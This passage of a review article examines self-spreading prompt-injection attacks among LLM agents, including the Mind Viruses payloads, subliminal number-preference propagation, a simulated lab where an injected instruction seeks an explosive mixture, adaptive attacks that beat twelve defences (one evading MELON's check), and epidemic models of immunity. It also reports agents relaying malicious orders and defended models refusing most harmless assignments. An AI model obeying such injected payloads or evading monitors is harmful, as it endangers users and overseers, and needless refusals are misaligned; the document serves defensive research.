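The most prominent attempt was a request for agents to post in the forum m/askmoltys, save the request in memory and add its full text to every future post. Seven accounts that posted at the same regular intervals produced most of the activity. Some other agents obeyed, but they soon stopped after the seven did. The request had apparently never spread beyond its first readers. "Crustafarianism", a mock religion for agents, lasted slightly longer after its main promoter slowed down, but it had also become popular among people, who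 may have told their own agents about it.

This is fairly good evidence that no openly self-copying message took hold on Moltbook. It is weaker evidence about gradual persuasion, because the search began with phrases such as "you must share" and covered only public posts, not what agents saved in their files.

*Mind Viruses* concludes that these payloads pose a "real but currently limited risk". They are costly to develop and often fail when used on a different model. Attackers also often don't need them. They can flood a site that every agent reads with posts, and when a team of coding agents shares one machine, compromising one agent compromises them all. The researchers expect self-spreading ideas to become more useful to attackers when companies have many specialised agents and outsiders can reach only a few of them.

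They also note that the results could be too pessimistic, because their agents started with little context and could edit their own system prompts, and the meetings allowed more conversation than many real exchanges would. The results could instead be too optimistic, because infected agents had few tools and little time, and a better search might find stronger payloads.

Longer tests can reveal effects that short meetings miss. Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* describes a 16-day experiment with 80 agents in eight simulated worlds. Some agents recognised hostile content and warned their neighbours, but continued to engage with it. In one case, agents returned to a malicious web address about 46 hours later because it was still in their memory. In every world affected by false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking, and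 could then pass it on as true. A false claim can therefore spread without any instruction to copy it, so a vaccine aimed at such instructions would miss it.

### A preference that no agent mentions

Weckbecker and colleagues removed even the topic from the messages. Their attack, Thought Virus, uses odd associations inside a model. If the system prompt tells Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to love the number 613, the model becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers call this subliminal prompting. Their main experiment used six copies of the model in a chain:

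1. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a single agent and chose the ten that most increased its tendency to name a particular animal.
2. They told the first agent in the chain to love one of these numbers and to spread that love. The other five had an ordinary prompt for a helpful assistant.
3. The first agent wrote to the second, the second wrote to the third, and so on.
4. They then asked each agent for its favourite animal 200 times, with the messages it had sent and received still in its context window. They repeated this for 20 conversations.

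They discarded the conversations in which an agent named the target animal (under 1%). They also repeated the test with ten random numbers, because talking about any number can change a model's answers.

With the most effective number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as a model that had had no conversation, and the sixth agent named it 9.4 times as often. These multiples make the effect sound larger than it is, because the baseline rate was very low. The first agent cannot have named the lion in more than 100% of its answers, so the baseline was at most 0.07%. At 9.4 times that rate, the sixth agent still named the lion in fewer than 1% of answers.

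The comparison with random numbers is more informative. The table shows the average rate at which agents named the animal after a conversation about one of the ten chosen numbers, divided by the rate after a conversation about a random number.

| Agent | Lion | Chimpanzee | Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.2 | 217.3 | 3.4 |
| Second | 6.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Third | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
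| Fifth | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Sixth | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The steepest drop usually comes at the first hop, when the preference has to travel in a message instead of a system prompt. The difference from random numbers was statistically significant for six of the ten animals tested at the fourth agent, five at the fifth and three at the sixth. The results changed little when the last agent's reply travelled back up the chain. The preference spreads, but it fades too quickly for a long chain to be a promising route for an attack. Weckbecker and colleagues suggest that agents arranged around a central one might be more exposed, because each would be only a hop or two from the source.

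A second test measured whether this kind of conversation could cause harm. Three agents talked in the same way and then answered 684 multiple-choice questions based on common misconceptions. Without a conversation, the model got 78.7% right. The third agent averaged 73.8% after conversations about numbers chosen to make it less truthful, compared with 74.2% when the numbers were chosen to make it more truthful. Most of the loss therefore came from discussing favourite numbers at all, and the choice of number made a difference of about three questions in 684. The preprint's subtitle used the phrase "viral misalignment", but the version listed for the 2026 ICML conference is titled *Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems*, which describes the results better.

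Weckbecker and colleagues argue that neither of the usual defences stops the attack, because rewording a message doesn't remove the preference and a filter for malicious content has nothing to detect. The evidence reasonably supports the first point, since the preference persisted after several agents had put the messages in their own words. But the messages did contain a fixed element, the number, and the researchers suspect that the effect weakened partly because agents sometimes left it out.

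A signature for the number would still be of little use. The link between 613 and lions is specific to one model, and another model may link 613 to something else or to nothing. A defender would need a separate list for every model and every preference of concern, and a signature for 613 would also match harmless text such as invoices. In a group of agents built on different models, an agent could pass on the enthusiasm for 613 without acquiring the preference for lions. Testing that agent for the preference would find nothing, though its messages could still affect the next agent.

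Testing behaviour directly is also hard when the effect is this small. Weckbecker and colleagues knew which animal to look for and collected thousands of answers from each position in the chain. An administrator who suspected that the office assistant had an unstated preference would first have to guess what the preference was about.

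## How well warnings and implanted memories protect, and what they cost

Open persuasion is easier to guard against than an unstated preference, because a defender can tell an agent what to expect. Researchers have put written warnings in the agent's prompt and given it false memories of having already refused a similar request. Both are non-parametric vaccines and easy to install. Their value depends on whether they still work against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and keeps revising the attack, and on how much ordinary work the agent refuses afterwards.

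### A laboratory run by seven agents

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemical research facility staffed entirely by LLM agents. An agent called Atlas managed the project, and another, Deng, operated the laboratory robot. The other five searched the literature, modelled experiments, designed equipment, advised on chemistry and safety, and analysed data. Each agent could message its colleagues and run Python code. A run went like this:

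1. Atlas received a legitimate assignment, to improve the crystal structure of a porous material, and began handing out tasks.
2. Once the agents had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the five specialists, chosen at random. They spared Atlas because its orders carry authority, and Deng because it would probably obey at once without telling anyone.
3. The instruction asked for a mixture of chemicals that would explode, and told the agent to inform the rest of the team.
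4. The run ended when an agent ordered the robot to make the mixture, when the agents stopped writing to each other, or when they reached a limit on messages.

The agents mostly reworded the instruction as they passed it on. In one run, the chemistry adviser told a colleague that an important client urgently needed a chemical blend. The colleague dropped its own project and passed the request to Atlas, the manager. Atlas then told Deng to get the robot ready and follow the safety protocols, so the attack reached Deng as a routine order.

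The researchers tested four defences, giving every agent in a run the same one. Passive instructions were a few sentences in the system prompt telling the agent to watch for jailbreak attempts. Active instructions also told it to alert the other agents. The other two defences were "vaccines", which were false memories placed at the start of the agent's history.

In one passive vaccine, a human orders the agent to flood the laboratory to test the drains. The agent in the memory reasons that this would damage the equipment and ignores the message as spam. In one active vaccine, Atlas orders the agent to have the robot send the microscopes to a street address. The agent in that memory suspects that someone has hijacked Atlas, and it warns a colleague about a possible security breach. None of the memories includes an explosion, so the agents had to generalise from one kind of bad order to another.

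A vaccine of this kind uses memory poisoning to protect the agent. Dong and colleagues' attack worked because agents copy the reasoning in their stored records, and the vaccine adds a record of a refusal for them to copy. Because that record is also implanted, a harness that discards records without a genuine origin would discard the vaccine too, unless somebody made an exception for it.

### Fewer explosions

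The researchers ran each combination of model and defence 36 times, using 12 versions of the malicious instruction three times each. The table shows the percentage of runs without an explosion.

| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 | 72 | 67 | 94 | 81 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 92 |
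| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 | 94 | 92 | 78 | 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 69 | 81 | 50 | 86 |
| Average | 77 | 87 | 88 | 83 | 90 |

Active vaccines did best on average, reducing explosions from 23% of runs to 10%. They beat active instructions by only four runs in 180, which is too few to rank the two reliably. The passive vaccine's average gain is small enough to be chance, and the vaccine made no difference for GPT-4o mini. Both kinds of instruction seem to have made matters worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

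This measure of robustness also counts a run as safe if the agents accepted the instruction but weren't competent enough to tell the robot what to do. That may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the five models, scored as well without a defence as GPT-4 Turbo.

Newer models have replaced all five, so these percentages are a poor guide to how today's agents would behave. The comparison between kinds of defence, especially of their side effects, is more likely to hold.

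### The price in cooperation

To measure those side effects, Peigné and colleagues took 30 agents from the middle of ordinary runs, each with seven messages of history. They added a defence and gave the agent one of six unusual but harmless assignments. GPT-4o judged whether the agent accepted. The table shows the percentage of assignments accepted, out of 180 for each combination.

| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
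|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92 | 80 | 88 | 97 | 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64 | 29 | 43 | 64 | 63 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 98 | 68 | 74 | 97 | 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 92 | 26 | 17 | 92 | 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 92 | 64 | 78 | 91 | 91 |
| Average | 87 | 52 | 61 | 88 | 88 |

The August version of GPT-4o shows most clearly why a defence should not be judged by explosions alone. With active instructions it never caused an explosion, but it refused five out of six harmless assignments.

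The vaccinated agents accepted as many assignments as the undefended ones. By this measure, only the instructions reduced collaboration, although the paper's abstract says that the defences tend to reduce it.

The choice of assignments probably explains part of the gap. All six were about toxic substances or other health hazards, including one that asked for the lethal dose of pharmaceutical waste in drinking water. A model that has just read a paragraph about jailbreak attempts is likely to see such an assignment as one.

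The same assignments were a much easier test for the vaccines. All four false memories in the paper's appendix begin with the word "URGENT" or "CRITICAL", and ten of the 12 malicious instructions also invoke an emergency or a pressing deadline, but none of the harmless assignments does. So the vaccinated agents may have learned to distrust urgent requests, and this test couldn't have detected that.

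That would be a serious flaw in a laboratory. In one of the active vaccines, the suspicious message is a human's order to evacuate the building because of possible contamination. In this implanted memory, the agent plans to check whether the danger is real, but it also tells a colleague that it has received a malicious instruction. An agent that learned from this memory might treat a real evacuation order in the same way. In an office, it might do the same with a genuine last-minute request from the finance director. A fairer test would include urgent messages that the agent should obey.

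Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd assignments is only a proxy for working well together. They didn't measure whether vaccinated agents made as much progress on the porous material. They also call their reliance on simple attacks a major limitation, since nobody rewrote the 12 instructions after seeing which defence was in place. An attacker who knew about the vaccines would probably start by wording the instructions more calmly.

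### A warning about ideas that spread

*Mind Viruses* did let the attack adapt. Its defence was one paragraph at the end of OpenClaw's default SOUL.md. A model wrote it in one attempt, and nobody tuned it. The paragraph tells the agent that some other agents carry "mind viruses" and that it should help stop them. It also tells the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on to the next agent.

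With this paragraph in place, the four action payloads, such as the one that deletes files, stopped spreading. Many warned agents also persuaded the infected agent to remove the payload from its own SOUL.md. One cured agent left itself a note listing the tricks that had fooled it, with advice to consult other agents when in doubt.

The researchers then evolved new payloads to get past the warning, using agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The model that rewrote the payloads could read the failed conversations and see what the warned agents objected to. After 15 generations and more than 150 payloads, none had spread beyond the first new agent, and the vast majority hadn't convinced even that one.

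The most successful new payload promoted the cryptocurrency. It was worded as a practical tip about which files survive a memory wipe, without the earlier talk of traditions and protocols. It infected the first new agent about 5% of the time.

In a few cases, the warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the payload on. This is harmless if the action is creating a text file, but if it were deleting the user's files, the warning would have protected every agent except the one that read the message. The "near-total immunity" in the paper's abstract is therefore immunity to spreading, and a defender who also wants to stop single-target attacks needs another defence as well.

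The researchers plausibly suggest that the warning held because it describes the instruction to spread, which their payloads needed to survive. An attacker who tones down that instruction to get past the warning also makes the payload less likely to spread. The researchers concede that a jailbreak might make a model ignore its entire system prompt, but they expect that defenders could respond with small changes to the warning.

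Written warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm. The *Mind Viruses* paragraph may have worked better because it described the attack itself, although the two studies also used different models and payloads.

The reported results for the warning count infections but not the harmless requests that a warned agent refuses. This gap is important because Peigné and colleagues' instructions also looked sensible, yet some models given them lost most of their cooperation. "Add the new supplier to your contacts and let the other assistants know" is an ordinary office request, but it fails the test set out in the warning.

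### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Over the years, many defences have looked excellent until someone attacked them properly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Those tests had typically used a fixed list of known attacks, or a general-purpose search program that took no account of the defence.

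The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead attacked each defence in a loop. The attacker proposes some wordings, scores how well they work, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers had four ways of running this loop:

- In the search attack, a language model rewrites earlier attempts after reading how the target responded, and a second model grades the results from 1 to 10. It could make up to 800 tries per scenario.
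- In the reinforcement-learning attack, the attacker model is itself trained on its successes. It got five tries in each session and 32 sessions for each example.
- The gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose tokens. The researchers found this kind of attack unreliable and used it against only one defence.
- In the human attack, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

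Defences that only add to the prompt did badly. Spotlighting marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Against these defences, the success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed set of attacks but more than 95% for the search attack.

Models trained to resist attacks did no better. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. For MetaSecAlign, a later model from some of the same developers, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

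Attackers can adapt to a particular defence, such as MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs, they must have come from an instruction hidden in the outputs. When the search program was given this information, it added a line telling any system that was only summarising the text to ignore the instruction. The agent then followed the instruction in the first run but not in the second. The attack succeeded in 95% of scenarios, compared with 76% when the program had no information about the defence.

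The next table gives the AgentDojo results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last four defences are classifiers that filter suspicious text.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Median tries before success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
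| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

The defences that barely reduced the agent's usefulness gave little protection. PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harmed the agent's usefulness, but this overstates the harm from PromptGuard, which reduced usefulness by about two percentage points and gave almost no protection.

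Changing the model gave a better trade-off between security and usefulness. The search attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence in 75% of scenarios, about the same as against Gemini with PIGuard, while GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of its ordinary tasks. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so a developer who had tested it only with that attack would have concluded that it was already safe.

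### What a 95% success rate means

These percentages are the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 800 tries worked, so they don't mean that 95 out of 100 hostile emails get through. Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with plenty of resources could break each defence, and deliberately didn't measure how hard it was.

In the human competition, MELON reduced the share of submissions that worked against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on one task from 11.1% to 0.4%. That helps against an attacker who gets only one attempt. But Spotlighting coincided with a rise from 28.8% to 43.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Contestants won prizes for shortening attacks that already worked, so neither comparison cleanly isolates the defence's effect.

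Most criminals don't have 500 people helping them, and someone attacking the office assistant can't see how it responds to each email. But he can often buy access to the same product and practise on his own copy, as Håkon Måløy did when he reworded his attack to get past Microsoft's fixes. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as part of a defence because filters stop unsophisticated attacks.

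The study also left out an important group of defences, CaMeL and similar systems. Their planning model never sees the hostile text, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the study's scenarios. The researchers add that such systems suit only some tasks. The results therefore count against defences that depend on a model recognising or ignoring an attack, but not against limits on what a deceived agent can do.

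The results also don't settle what training can achieve. Nasr and colleagues cite earlier image-recognition research in which training on a fixed set of attacks failed, but training against attacks optimised during training gave meaningful protection. StruQ is an example of the first approach, and OpenAI's training against GPT-Red, which began later, is an example of the second.

### Why the warning held when other defences fell

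An untuned paragraph withstood 15 generations of attack, while attackers broke researchers' carefully built defences within a few dozen tries. Both results can be right because the attackers faced different tasks.

The number of attempts doesn't explain much by itself. *Mind Viruses* tried more than 150 payloads, and the search attack usually needed far fewer tries. If the 150 were split evenly among the four actions, though, each had only about 40.

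The quality of the search probably mattered more. The usual evolutionary method in *Mind Viruses* couldn't find a file-deletion payload that spread on Claude Haiku 4.5, even without the warning. The researchers found one only when they had a coding agent, Claude Code, read the transcripts and revise a single payload at a time. So the evolutionary method's failure against warned agents is weak evidence that the warning works, at least for file deletion. No human attackers took part either. Nasr and colleagues gave the same 29 scenarios to a search attack and to human contestants. The search attack succeeded in 69% of them, while the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

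Most of the attacks were readable prose that a language model had written and revised, rather than strings of text optimised to confuse a model, so the two studies' methods were more alike than they might seem. One attack that got past the Protect AI filter would pass for an ordinary email. It said that, under a new company policy, anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to delete a tracking file.

Nasr and colleagues' attackers, however, put their exact words into a tool's output, while in *Mind Viruses* the words had to come from an infected agent in conversation. Infected agents do not relay messages reliably. In one exchange, the infected agent told its target that it had noticed the pressure language in its own payload. The target joined in anyway, but it had no warning paragraph in its prompt.

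The payload also had to do more than the attacks in the AgentDojo tests, where the attacker typically succeeded once the agent had carried out a single task, such as sending an email. A spreading payload has to make each agent perform the action, save the text and pass it on. If each of those three stages has an independent 50% chance of working, the payload succeeds with one agent 12.5% of the time and with two in a row about 1.6% of the time. The request to pass the text on also makes the payload easier to detect.

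This suggests that a warning could do a lot to protect the office assistant against the self-propagating salary email but little against the single-target one, which contains no instruction to copy it. This is a guess, because neither team ran the other's test. A better experiment would test warned agents against both the search attack and human contestants, and count thefts and copies separately.

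Peigné and colleagues tested their vaccines against a dozen fixed instructions, the easiest test of all. Given what happened to Spotlighting, the 90% average for active vaccines shouldn't be taken as an estimate of how they would do against someone trying to beat them.

### When nearly every block is a mistake

A defence can also fail by being right too rarely. Suppose one message in 10,000 to the office assistant contains an attack. A filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages. That 1% is the filter's autoimmunity rate, and it is at the strict end of the range that Shen and colleagues propose for their vaccines. Out of a million messages:

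| | Messages | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The filter blocks 10,094 messages, and only 95 of them are attacks:

share of blocks that are correct = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the blocks are mistakes, with about 105 mistaken blocks for every attack caught. A worker who gets 200 emails a day would have two legitimate ones blocked daily and would receive a real attack about once every 50 days.

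Detecting more attacks would hardly reduce the share of blocks that are mistaken. Even if a filter caught every attack, 99% of the messages it blocked would be harmless, because it checks so many harmless messages. For half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one harmless message in 10,500.

The figure of one attack in 10,000 is invented, and the share of blocks that are correct depends heavily on it. If one message in 100 were an attack, about half the blocks would be correct. Tests of detectors often contain far more attacks than that. For example, one dataset in Dong and colleagues' test of GPT-4o as a guard had 135 malicious questions and 50 harmless ones. On that mixture, more than 99% of the example filter's blocks would be correct, so nobody running the test would notice a problem.

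How much harm a false alarm does depends on what happens to the blocked message. If the harness silently deletes it, a supplier may never get an answer. If the harness asks the worker to confirm, each false alarm takes only a few seconds, but someone who has approved a hundred of them is unlikely to read the next one carefully. The share of attacks stopped would then fall below 95%, even though the filter hadn't changed. An adaptive attacker would lower it further, and the filter would still block harmless messages at the same rate.

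Some attackers may try to cause false alarms. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on a defence that writes its own security policies after seeing an attack succeed. Without accessing the defence's memory, the attacker supplies a genuine attack, and the defence learns a policy from it that can block legitimate work long afterwards. The policy may still block the original attacks, so the defence would pass a test that replayed only those.

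## Protecting a whole population of agents

A defence that sometimes fails can still stop an attack from spreading if enough agents have it. Vaccination can end an outbreak among people even if some are unvaccinated, because the disease dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many agents need protection. Deciding who supplies the vaccines is harder, because agents that accept them from one another give attackers a new channel.

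### How many agents must be immune

Suppose an infected agent passes a payload to k other agents, and each of them adopts it with probability p. The infected agent then infects pk others on average. This number is the attack's reproduction number. If pk is 2, one infection leads to two, then four, then eight. If pk is below 1, the attack dies out. An attack can therefore keep spreading only if each infected agent passes the payload to more than 1/p others on average.

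Now suppose a share v of the agents is immune. Only the remaining 1 − v can catch the payload, so the reproduction number falls to pk(1 − v). It drops below 1 when

v > 1 − 1/(pk)

The review *Emergence* (2025) gives the same threshold for herd immunity to human diseases.

The chain experiment in *Mind Viruses* supplies a value for p. After the first hop, the success rate was 55% for agents with the payload in SOUL.md, which made 88% of the attempts, and 17% for the rest. The average is

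p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

These payloads would therefore need more than about two contacts per infected agent to keep spreading. With five contacts, pk is 2.5, and more than 1 − 1/2.5, or 60%, of agents would have to be immune to stop the spread. The researchers had selected payloads that spread well, so less immunity would stop a typical attempt.

For AgentWorm, Zhang and colleagues assumed that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. They multiplied this by the measured success rates to get 2.0 new infections per cycle for agents running Kimi K2.5 and 4.2 for those running MiniMax M2.5. By the formula, 50% and 76% of agents, respectively, would need to be immune to stop the spread.

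But an infected agent can keep spreading the worm after one cycle. In the same projection, owners clean up each infected agent with a probability of 5% per cycle, so an infection lasts about 20 cycles. Over that time the reproduction number is 21 to 32, and the immune share would have to be 95% to 97%. This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes new contacts in every cycle. An agent that keeps writing to the same five colleagues can infect at most those five, however long it stays infected, which caps the required share at 80%. Still, the gap between 50% and 95% for the same worm on the same model shows how much the required share depends on fast cleanup.

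Cleanup also has to reach most infected agents at about the same time. *Mind Viruses* warns that a payload could otherwise spread through the network again. If an administrator misses ten infected agents and the reproduction number is 2.5, the next three rounds produce roughly 25, 62 and 156 new infections, some of them in agents the administrator has just cleaned.

### Hubs, hidden contacts and shared models

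The formula assumes that agents mix at random, that p is the same for all of them, and that immunity is complete. None of these assumptions is likely to hold in a real company.

Some agents have far more contacts than others. A help-desk agent might exchange messages with the whole company, while the office assistant deals with a few suppliers. Such a hub is more likely to catch a payload and can pass it to more agents afterwards. *A Network Science Perspective on Evaluating Deep Graph Generative Models* (2026) uses a standard estimate of the threshold that takes this into account:

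threshold for p = (average of k) / (average of k² − average of k)

If every agent has five contacts, the threshold is 5 / (25 − 5), or 25%. It is higher than 1/5 because an agent can't usefully send the payload back to the agent that infected it. If 90% of agents have two contacts and 10% have 32, the average is still five, but the average of the squared contact counts is 106, and the threshold falls to 5 / (106 − 5), or about 5%.

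With p at 0.50, a defender who vaccinated agents at random would have to protect about 90% of this uneven population, compared with 50% of the even one. Protecting only the hubs would also be enough, because each remaining agent has two contacts, one of which infected it, so it has a 50% chance of infecting at most one more. The defender's best first step is therefore to find and protect the agents with the most contacts, which takes a tenth of the vaccines.

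Some contacts are hard to find, however. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for unintended connections between test runs that were supposed to be independent. With the default settings of the coding agent mini-SWE-agent, two runs in separate containers shared a network, and a program in one could read data from the other. Turning off the receiving container's network closed the path. The researchers supplied the address themselves, so the test shows that the path exists but not that an agent would find it.

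People also connect agents without meaning to. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that have private memories and never communicate, but whose users send each other files. In the main attack, an assistant reads a poisoned report and remembers an instruction to pass every new document through an outside service. The attacker's service adds a fresh copy of the payload to each document, so the payload doesn't weaken as it spreads. In larger simulations, the attack reached 60% to 80% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, although Luna had failed on only about 3% of OpenAI's own indirect injections. The attackers had tuned their wording for each model, with no limit on attempts. A company could stop this version by blocking outgoing connections to unknown services.

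The number of files people share affects whether such an attack can last. Assistants received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the quietest of these simulated workplaces and 4.6 in the busiest. If p were 0.50 in both, the reproduction number would be about 0.6 in the quietest and 2.3 in the busiest, so the attack could last only in the busiest, even with the same assistants.

A virus can also spread through a cluster of unprotected agents even when average immunity is above the threshold. Suppose 75% of the agents in an industry are immune, well above the 60% threshold, but the unprotected quarter all work for one company and write mostly to each other. Inside that company the reproduction number is still close to 2.5. Such clusters are quite likely, because a company will often run all its agents on one model with the same instructions and defences.

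Agents that share a model and a vaccine also have the same weaknesses, to a greater degree than vaccinated people do. If an attacker finds wording that defeats the vaccine on one of them, it works on all of them, and the immune share of the population can fall from 60% to zero in a day.

### The epidemic equations in *Agent-Native Immune System*

Shen and colleagues model a population of agents with four equations, adapted from a standard model of disease:

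```
dS/dt = −βSI + γR − δVS
dI/dt =  βSI − σI
dR/dt =  σI − γR
dV/dt =  δVS + ηH − ωV
```

S, I, R and V are the susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated agents, and each line gives the rate at which one group grows or shrinks. Infection moves agents from S to I at a rate set by β. Infected agents recover at rate σ, then lose their resistance at rate γ and become susceptible again. H is the supply of new vaccines from the harness, η sets how fast it arrives, and ω is the rate at which vaccines stop working.

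In a model like this, agents only move between groups, so the four lines should add up to zero. The infection and recovery terms do cancel, but two terms remain:

d(S + I + R + V)/dt = ηH − ωV

Agents whose vaccine lapses leave V but don't return to S, so they drop out of the model. New vaccines add agents to V without taking them from another group. For example, if ηH is 0.1 and ω is 0.05, V can settle at 2, meaning 200% of the population is vaccinated.

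Because these agents are missing, the model underestimates the risk of another outbreak. Suppose an infected agent would infect 1.8 others in a fully susceptible population. If half the agents are vaccinated, it infects 0.9, and the attack dies out. If those vaccines then expire and no more are supplied, the reproduction number rises back to 1.8. In the model's equations, however, S stays at one half, so the model never predicts the second outbreak.

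Shen and colleagues also wrongly describe δ as the probability that a vaccinated agent blocks an infection attempt. The term δVS moves susceptible agents into the vaccinated group when they meet vaccinated ones, so δ is the rate at which agents vaccinate each other. Nothing in the equations represents how well a vaccine works, and vaccinated agents never become infected, whatever the value of δ.

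The following version repairs both faults. It gives δ the meaning in the paper's description, and a new letter, c, sets how fast agents share vaccines:

```
dS/dt = −βSI + γR + ωV − (ηH + cV)S
dI/dt =  βSI + (1 − δ)βVI − σI
dR/dt =  σI − γR
dV/dt =  (ηH + cV)S − ωV − (1 − δ)βVI
```

Agents with lapsed vaccines now return to S, new vaccines go to agents that already exist, and a vaccinated agent can still catch an attack its vaccine fails to block. Every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total number of agents stays constant.

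The repaired version also shows what happens when immunity is incomplete. If R₀ is the reproduction number without vaccines, the share that needs vaccination becomes

v > (1 − 1/R₀) / δ

When R₀ is 2.5, a vaccine that blocks 80% of infections must reach 75% of agents to stop the spread, compared with 60% for a perfect vaccine. If the vaccine blocks less than 60% of infections, even vaccinating every agent isn't enough. For example, the strongest written warning tested against AgentWorm cut its success rate from 65% to 37%, so it blocked about 43% of infections. If every agent had the warning and contacted five others, each infected agent would still infect an average of 5 × 0.37, or 1.85, and the worm would keep spreading.

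Shen and colleagues didn't fit their equations to data or run them, so correcting the equations doesn't overturn any result in the paper. The correction would matter to someone who used the equations to decide how often to renew vaccines.

### Agent Smith: one image in a simulated population

The containment rule behind much of this work comes from an early experiment. Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, simulated agents that chat about pictures. Each agent had an album of ten images and a short memory of its latest chats. A round went like this:

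1. The simulation divided the agents at random into questioners and answerers and paired them up.
2. Each questioner planned what to talk about, and its harness retrieved the image from its album that best matched the plan.
3. The questioner sent the image with a question, and the answerer replied.
4. The answerer's harness saved the image in its album and dropped the oldest one.

The attackers made tiny changes to one image so that harnesses would retrieve it whatever the plan was and both agents in a chat would produce a harmful sentence. Step 4 copied the image, so no agent had to decide to pass it on. In a population of 256 agents, about 98% were producing the harmful sentence by round 24. Ordinary text instructions to spread the same content infected no agents.

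The best-known result is for a million agents, almost all of which were infected before round 32. The paper's opening figure shows the attack starting with one agent, but according to the methods section, the researchers put the image into 1,024 albums to save computing time. By their formula, starting from one agent would take about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions. The shortcut therefore affects the number of rounds much more than the conclusion that almost all the agents become infected, provided the first infection doesn't die out by chance.

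Gu and colleagues write β for the probability that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ for the probability that an infected agent recovers in a given round. The share c of agents carrying the image then changes as

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The infection dies out if β ≤ 2γ. The 2 is there because an agent asks the questions in only half its chats. This condition is the earlier threshold in another form. An infection lasts 1/γ rounds on average, so the agent has on average 1/(2γ) chances to pass it on, and the reproduction number is β/(2γ). If β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1, the reproduction number is 4 and the infection settles at 75% of agents. A defender could contain it by cutting β to 0.2 or raising γ to 0.4.

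Agents in this simulation recovered only when the image dropped out of a full album. Cutting the album from ten images to two sped up recovery, but in one set of tests it only delayed 90% infection from about round 18 to round 23.

Some weaker versions of the image spread quickly through the albums but seemed to fail, because few agents produced the exact harmful sentence. A defender who counted only harmful outputs would have missed the agents carrying the image, as with AgentWorm's asymptomatic carriers.

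Using different models didn't protect the population either. When half the agents ran one model and half another, an image optimised against both infected nearly all of them. The attackers needed access to both models, so mixing models made the attack harder but didn't prevent it.

### A cure that spreads the same way

Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets their condition. *Cowpox* tried to meet it with a defence that spreads the same way the attack does. The defender controls a few agents and can't change the others. When one of these few agents receives an image that makes it produce something harmful, the agent's software alters that image, or a harmless one, until harnesses retrieve it ahead of the infectious one. The altered image leads to normal conversation and spreads from album to album, and agents that have it stop passing on the harmful image.

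With four defending agents in a population of 128, the results across four versions of the attack were:

| | No defence | With the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share infected at one time | 99–100% | 55–78% |
| Infected at least once by round 32 | 94–100% | 84–92% |
| Infected in round 50 | 94–99% | 0–3% |

The cure ended the outbreak, but most agents caught the infection first. That would be a good result if infected agents only said something offensive, but recovery would come too late for most of them if the payload made each agent send out a salary file. With 16 defending agents instead of four, the peak infection rate fell to about 40%, because a defending agent encountered the infectious image sooner.

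The researchers prove that the cure eventually takes over if a cured agent is more likely to convert an infected one than the reverse. Their equations keep the total number of agents constant, unlike those of Shen and colleagues. However, the proof assumes that agents never lose the cure. In the simulation, albums dropped old images, so agents could become susceptible again.

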